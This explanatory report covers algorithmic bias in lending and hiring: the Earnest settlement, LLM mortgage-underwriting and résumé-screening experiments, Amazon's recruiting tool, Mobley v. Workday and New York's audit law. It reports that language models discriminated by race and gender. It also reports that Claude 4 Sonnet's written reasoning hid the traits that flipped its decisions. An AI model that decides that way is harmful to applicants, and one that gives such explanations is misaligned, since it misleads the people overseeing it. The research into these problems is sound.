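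Both arguments have merit. The test cannot show whether the 0.3-point loss is real, but if it is, a company that makes a million loans will lose money because of it. The monitor's approach also gives a company with little data more freedom to change its model than a company with a lot of data, because more data narrows the range of uncertainty. A limit on how much money a lender may lose would avoid this problem, but somebody would have to choose the amount.

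In July 2025 Earnest, a student-loan company, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general. Its refinancing model had used the average default rate of former students at an applicant's college. The attorney general said that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage in approvals and loan terms, and that Earnest had failed to test its models for such effects. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest used a rule that automatically refused some immigrants, and that it gave inaccurate explanations for refusals.

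The settlement requires Earnest to test its models and oversee them better. No court ruled on the allegations, so the case does not establish how large a disparity must be to be unlawful. A college's default rate may help predict whether its graduates repay, but a lender that uses it judges applicants partly by what their classmates did. A fair test would be whether the applicant's own income and payment record predict repayment nearly as well without it. Massachusetts can still pursue such cases under state law, although the federal Regulation B no longer recognises the effects test.

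### Language models as mortgage underwriters

Researchers at Lehigh University asked commercial language models to assess real mortgage applications, varying only the stated race and credit score. The models recommended denying Black applicants more often than identical white applicants and charging them higher interest rates (*AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find*, 2024). On average, Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to have the same chance of approval, and about 30 points higher to get the same rate. The gaps were largest for applicants with low scores and for risky loans.

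This experiment is stronger evidence of disparate treatment than any of the mortgage studies, because the researchers controlled every difference between the applicants. It is weaker evidence about actual lending, because a lender would normally leave race out of the request and the experiment did not test a lender's complete system, with its own data, rules and human review.

Telling the model to make unbiased decisions eliminated the racial gap in mortgage approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates. This takes far less work than retraining a model, but it may work mainly when race is stated openly. In Hofmann and colleagues' experiments, models that generated favourable descriptions of Black people still generated harsher assessments of speakers of African American English. A mortgage file could reveal race through a name, an address or a written explanation of a missed payment.

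Since 2024, developers have replaced the models used in the Lehigh experiment, so the 120-point figure should not be applied to the models of late 2026. A lender can repeat the experiment on a current model by first changing the stated race on its own application forms, then changing only the name or the wording of a letter.

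## Hiring: from Amazon's recruiting tool to language models that screen resumes

Employers never see how the people they turned away would have done the job. Much of the evidence on hiring therefore comes from experiments in which researchers invent equally qualified applicants and change only the name.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

Public knowledge of Amazon's tool comes mainly from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. Amazon began the work in 2014. A team of about a dozen in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job and location, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past applicants' résumés. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars and was trained on ten years of résumés sent to the company, mostly by men.

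By 2015 Amazon's specialists had realised that the tool did not treat men and women alike for software and other technical jobs. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon corrected for these terms but could not be sure that the models would not use other proxies for gender. The models already scored résumés higher for verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés, and gave little weight to programming skills, which most applicants listed.

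Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people, and Dastin's sources said its results were almost random by the end. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that they had looked. Nobody has published the tool's scores or error rates. The case is good evidence that a model trained on mostly male applicants can learn to penalise women, but it is not known how large the penalty was or whether any woman missed out on a job because of it.

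### How employers treat the same résumés

The best human baseline comes from Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US companies and published the results in 2022. Employers contacted about 25 percent of applicants with distinctively white names and 23 percent with distinctively Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites a smaller gap from the same experiment, 1.6 points, which adjusts for employer and occupation.

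An earlier experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, published in 2004, found a gap of 3.2 percentage points between the callback rates for white and Black names in Boston and Chicago. Only about 6.5 percent of applicants with Black names got a callback, so white names received 50 percent more callbacks. In the newer experiment, white names received about 9 percent more. The two experiments covered different employers, so comparing them can't establish a trend.

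The racial gap varied widely between companies, and a fifth of them accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. A model with a two-point racial gap would therefore narrow the gap at the worst companies and widen it at many others. Kline and colleagues found no significant gender gap on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

### The same test on language models

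Researchers have repeated these experiments with language models in place of recruiters, and their results conflict.

In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three models that turn a text into a list of numbers, which lets software rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. Across nine occupations, the models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85 percent of tests and Black-associated names in 9 percent. They favoured men's names in 52 percent and women's in 11 percent.

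In the same year, Johann Gaebler and colleagues gave conversational models real applications for teaching jobs in a US school district, changing the applicants' apparent race and gender. They found moderate gaps, mostly in favour of women and racial minorities. A third team, led by Jiafu An, had five models score about 361,000 résumés. The models gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men. An experiment that averaged over both sexes could have missed the lower scores for Black men.

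Gao and colleagues compared 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and decide, "yes" or "no", whether an applicant should get a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants who had the same education and work history, one with a white-associated name and one with a Black-associated name. The table shows six of the models. A positive number means the model favoured white people or men.

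| Model | White minus Black, in points | Men minus women, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No significant gap | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

The largest racial gap in favour of Black applicants, 3.01 points, came from a small Llama model released in 2024. No model from 2024 or later significantly favoured white people or men.

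Even the 2023 model, GPT-3.5-turbo, gave both applicants the same answer in 94 percent of the 24,024 pairs. In the rest, it chose only the white applicant 953 times and only the Black applicant 443 times. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12 percent of the total, which is the reported gap of 2.12 points. Gao and colleagues stress that this exceeds the human gap of 1.6 points, but it is almost identical to the unadjusted human gap of 2.1 points.

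They suggest that developers' efforts to prevent discrimination first overshot and then settled near neutrality. This may be right, but the panel contains only one model from before 2024, so its results are weak evidence of a change between generations. Many of the models were also the smaller, cheaper versions in their families.

### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Wilson and Caliskan's 85 percent is the share of tests with a statistically significant preference for white names, regardless of how large the preference was. A model that preferred white names by half a point in every test could reach 100 percent if the samples were large enough. Their models also ranked résumés. A tiny difference in score can change an applicant's place in a ranking, but it goes undetected in a "yes" or "no" answer if it is too small to change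 that answer.

The models also had different purposes. Developers build ranking models for search, and they probably do less to train them not to discriminate than they do with public chatbots.

The wording of the request can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first used short prompts that told models not to discriminate and, like earlier researchers, found almost no bias. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

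When the prompt included details about Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash offered interviews to Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than to white applicants with the same résumé. Making the models reason before answering removed this gap, but it came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. The largest gap was about 12 points averaged over four versions of the instruction not to discriminate, and reached 15 points with some individual versions. Whenever realistic details produced a bias, it favoured Black people over white people and women over men. Meta's description mentions welcoming people from all backgrounds, but deleting such phrases made little difference.

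A change in how selective an employer is can widen the gap in interview rates between groups even if the model's preference stays the same. Suppose a model gives Green applicants an extra 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. If the employer interviews almost everyone, perhaps one applicant in 100 scores close enough to the threshold for 0.2 points to matter. If the threshold falls where scores are bunched together, it might be ten in 100, which makes the gap ten times as wide. A model that rejects everyone produces no gap. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone when told to be selective, so Karvonen and Marks had to use an older Claude model for that test.

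Asking the models for their reasons did not expose the bias. In one test, changing the applicant's race or gender reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, but its written reasoning discussed only qualifications and never mentioned either trait.

Removing names did not eliminate the bias either. Models favoured applicants who belonged to an alumni group of Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those with links to Georgetown or Emory. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that an applicant's college may indicate more than their race.

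Their remedy changes the numbers inside the model instead of its instructions. While a model reads a text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, or vectors. The researchers averaged the vectors for texts about Black people and for texts about white people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, *u*, which they scaled to length 1. The edit moves each vector *v* to a neutral position *b* along that direction:

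*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

If the white average is 4 along this direction and the Black average is 2, then *b* is 3 and everyone's value is set to 3. The same procedure works for gender. It reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1, but it also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. An employer can do this only with a model whose internals it can access, which rules out most of the leading commercial models.

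The choice of comparison also affects what a test can find. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names against the same résumés without them. Adding a name lowered the scores from some models and raised the scores from others. One Gemini model scored an underqualified résumé lower when it had a Black, Hispanic or white name than when it had no name, an effect that comparing only Black and white names could miss.

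The wording of job advertisements can also affect how models respond. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six models play job-seekers and rate their interest in a job from 1 to 10. When an advertisement used subtly exclusionary language, the models gave the lowest ratings when playing Black applicants, about 6.8 for both men and women. Inclusive wording largely removed the difference. These ratings reflect how models imagine job-seekers would react, and real job-seekers may react differently.

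As with the bank's postcode model, swapping names cannot detect a disparity that comes from the rest of the application, such as a penalty for career breaks that falls mostly on women. It would also miss the prejudice against African American English found in other experiments, because both résumés have the same wording. None of the experiments above covers the strongest models of December 2026, so an employer would have to test its own model with its own prompt and job advertisements.

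### What happens to the people hired

Tests with invented applicants cannot measure who gets a job after a company adopts a model. Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman studied this question in *Hiring as Exploration* using the records of a Fortune 500 company recruiting for professional jobs. They built a standard model to predict which applicants would receive an offer if interviewed. Its selections would have led to more offers per interview than the recruiters' did, but would have included far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

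They then built a model that adds a bonus to each applicant's estimated chance of an offer, and the bonus is larger when the estimate is less certain. In an invented example, a Blue applicant resembles thousands of past candidates and has an estimated 30 percent chance, so the model adds only one point. A Green applicant resembles only 20 past candidates and has an estimated 27 percent chance, so the model adds ten. The Green applicant is selected for an interview first, with a score of 37 to the Blue applicant's 31. The bonus for similar applicants shrinks as the model gets more data on how they do. This model also produced more offers per interview than the recruiters did, and it selected a more diverse group than they had.

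The study was a simulation that used the company's own hiring decisions, which may be biased, to judge applicants. But it shows that two models trained on the same records can have opposite effects on diversity.

In a randomised trial at a technology company, Bo Cowgill studied candidates whom a model chose but human screeners would have rejected. These candidates were 14 percent more likely than the screeners' choices to pass a blind interview and receive an offer. The model was more likely than the screeners to pick people without referrals or degrees from elite universities.

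Mallory Avery, Andreas Leibbrandt and Joseph Vecci tested AI recruitment in two field experiments on technology jobs. The gap between men's and women's application completion rates narrowed when applicants knew that AI would assess them. In the second experiment, human evaluators rated women lower than men, but seeing the AI's scores closed that gap.

In a larger trial published in 2025, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice, or a choice between the two. Recruiters made all the final decisions. The AI interviews led to 12 percent more job offers and nearly halved the share of applicants who reported gender discrimination. These reports measure applicants' experience, not whether men and women had equal chances.

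These studies are evidence that automated screening does not always narrow who gets hired. But the employers had agreed to let researchers examine their tools, and companies with worse tools are probably less willing to do so.

Human review may also offer less protection than employers hope. In another 2025 experiment by Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues, 528 people chose candidates, sometimes with advice from a simulated AI. They picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no advice or unbiased advice. When the advice was severely biased, they followed it about 90 percent of the time.

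### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells recruiting software, and its lawyers say more than 11,500 organisations use its products. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. According to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that employers had rejected him every time. He said he sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. Another application was for a job at Hewlett Packard that allegedly required the same qualifications as the contract work he was already doing there.

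A long run of rejections is weak evidence on its own. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that employers received more than 356 million applications through the system in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. Someone with a 2 percent chance at each job would have a 13 percent chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests that software made the decision, but the software might have been applying an employer's own rule, such as a required licence.

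The court has issued several rulings, none of them about whether the tools are biased.

| Date | What the court decided | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Workday can face claims as an agent of employers | Whether its tools harm any group |
| May 2025 | People over 40 may receive notice and join the age claim | Whether their cases are similar enough to try together |
| May 2026 | Workday may keep its bias tests confidential | What the tests found |
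| June 2026 | Californian law can apply to applicants elsewhere | Whether Workday broke it |

Workday argued in 2024 that it was a software vendor, not an employer. Judge Rita Lin replied that federal law also covers an employer's agents, and that Workday's customers had allegedly given it the task of rejecting or advancing applicants. At the hearing, she described a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not know, so if the law did not cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Software that only applies an employer's own criteria, which she later compared to a spreadsheet, would be different.

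Lin dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated on purpose but allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, she found that the number and timing of the rejections, together with the allegations about biased training data, made those claims plausible. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), Lin expanded the age claim by preliminarily approving a "collective", a group that people join by opting in. It covers people aged 40 or over who have applied for jobs since September 2020 and whom Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" but did not recommend, if the employer received that result or the system rejected them automatically. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called the standard for this approval a "low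 bar". The approval's only direct effect was to let the lawyers notify possible members.

Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software during the period. This number, which news reports often repeat, includes rejections by people and by employers that had not switched on any AI. Lin later ruled that the collective also covers features from HiredScore, a company Workday bought in 2024, as PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit* reported.

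The plaintiffs have struggled to get evidence, and their lawyers are partly at fault. In a January order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026), Lin wrote that the record strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They had received a list of Workday's customers in October 2025 but had not subpoenaed any of them.

The law also limited the evidence the plaintiffs could get. A magistrate judge ruled in May that Workday's bias tests were privileged and need not be disclosed, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The company did not have to produce its customers' records of applicants either, because it had no legal right to demand them. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Workday told HR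 Dive that it tests its products "rigorously" to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, but the plaintiffs cannot check this because the results are privileged.

The June ruling concerned the reach of Californian law and the wording of the complaint. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that state law could apply because Workday allegedly operated the tools from its Californian headquarters. Lin also let one plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, argue that the software uses medical leave and similar patterns as proxies for disability. According to lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, Workday had challenged only whether the plaintiff had permission to add that theory, not whether it was detailed enough. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the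 plaintiffs had not asked to add it.

A higher court could still end the age claim regardless of the evidence. Two federal appeals courts in other regions have held that the age-discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. Lin disagreed, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal the point early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday answered on 10 November 2026 with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes. One opposes the classes, and the other asks her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday says there is "no evidence" that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of them. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data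 did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.

Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. The argument would be stronger if it compared rates, because most applicants to any employer are rejected or hear nothing. A better test would compare interview rates for older and younger applicants. If employers using the feature interviewed 6 percent of older applicants and 10 percent of younger ones, while similar employers without it interviewed 8 percent and 10 percent, the gap would be two points wider with the feature, which would suggest that the tool was harming older people. This test requires applicants' ages or a substitute such as graduation year, which Lin suggested in 2025 for identifying members of the collective.

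The hearing on both motions is set for 9 March 2027. Nobody has yet proved in court whether Workday's tools put any group at a disadvantage.

### New York City's audit law

New York City tries to make evidence of bias in hiring software public before anyone sues. Since July 2023, it has enforced Local Law 144, which requires a yearly independent bias audit of software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates before using the software.

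The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool selects people, this is the ratio of selection rates used in the four-fifths rule. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces each group's selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants.

Using the median as the cutoff can be misleading, because few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose a tool scores 100 Green and 100 Blue people, and 50 of each are above the median, so the published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are Blue, the ratio among people interviewed is 5 to 15, or 0.33.

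Combining data from several jobs can also hide a gap. A tool might favour Blue applicants for office jobs and Green applicants for warehouse jobs, and the two gaps could cancel out. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) mentions Stanford research which found that a tool can pass an audit overall while systematically screening out particular groups. The city's audits also don't cover age or disability, both of which are at issue in Mobley's case.

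Few employers seem to publish anything. In a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software influences decisions enough to be covered. An outsider can't tell a company with no covered software from one that is ignoring the rules.

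The city did little to check whether companies complied. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years, and the city's telephone helpline misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring software. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

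The department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. The fines could be large because each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $500 for the first and $1,500 for each later one. A company that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe about $546,000. But until the city enforces the law, an employer with a poor ratio has a reason not to publish its audit, since rejected applicants could use it as evidence in a lawsuit.
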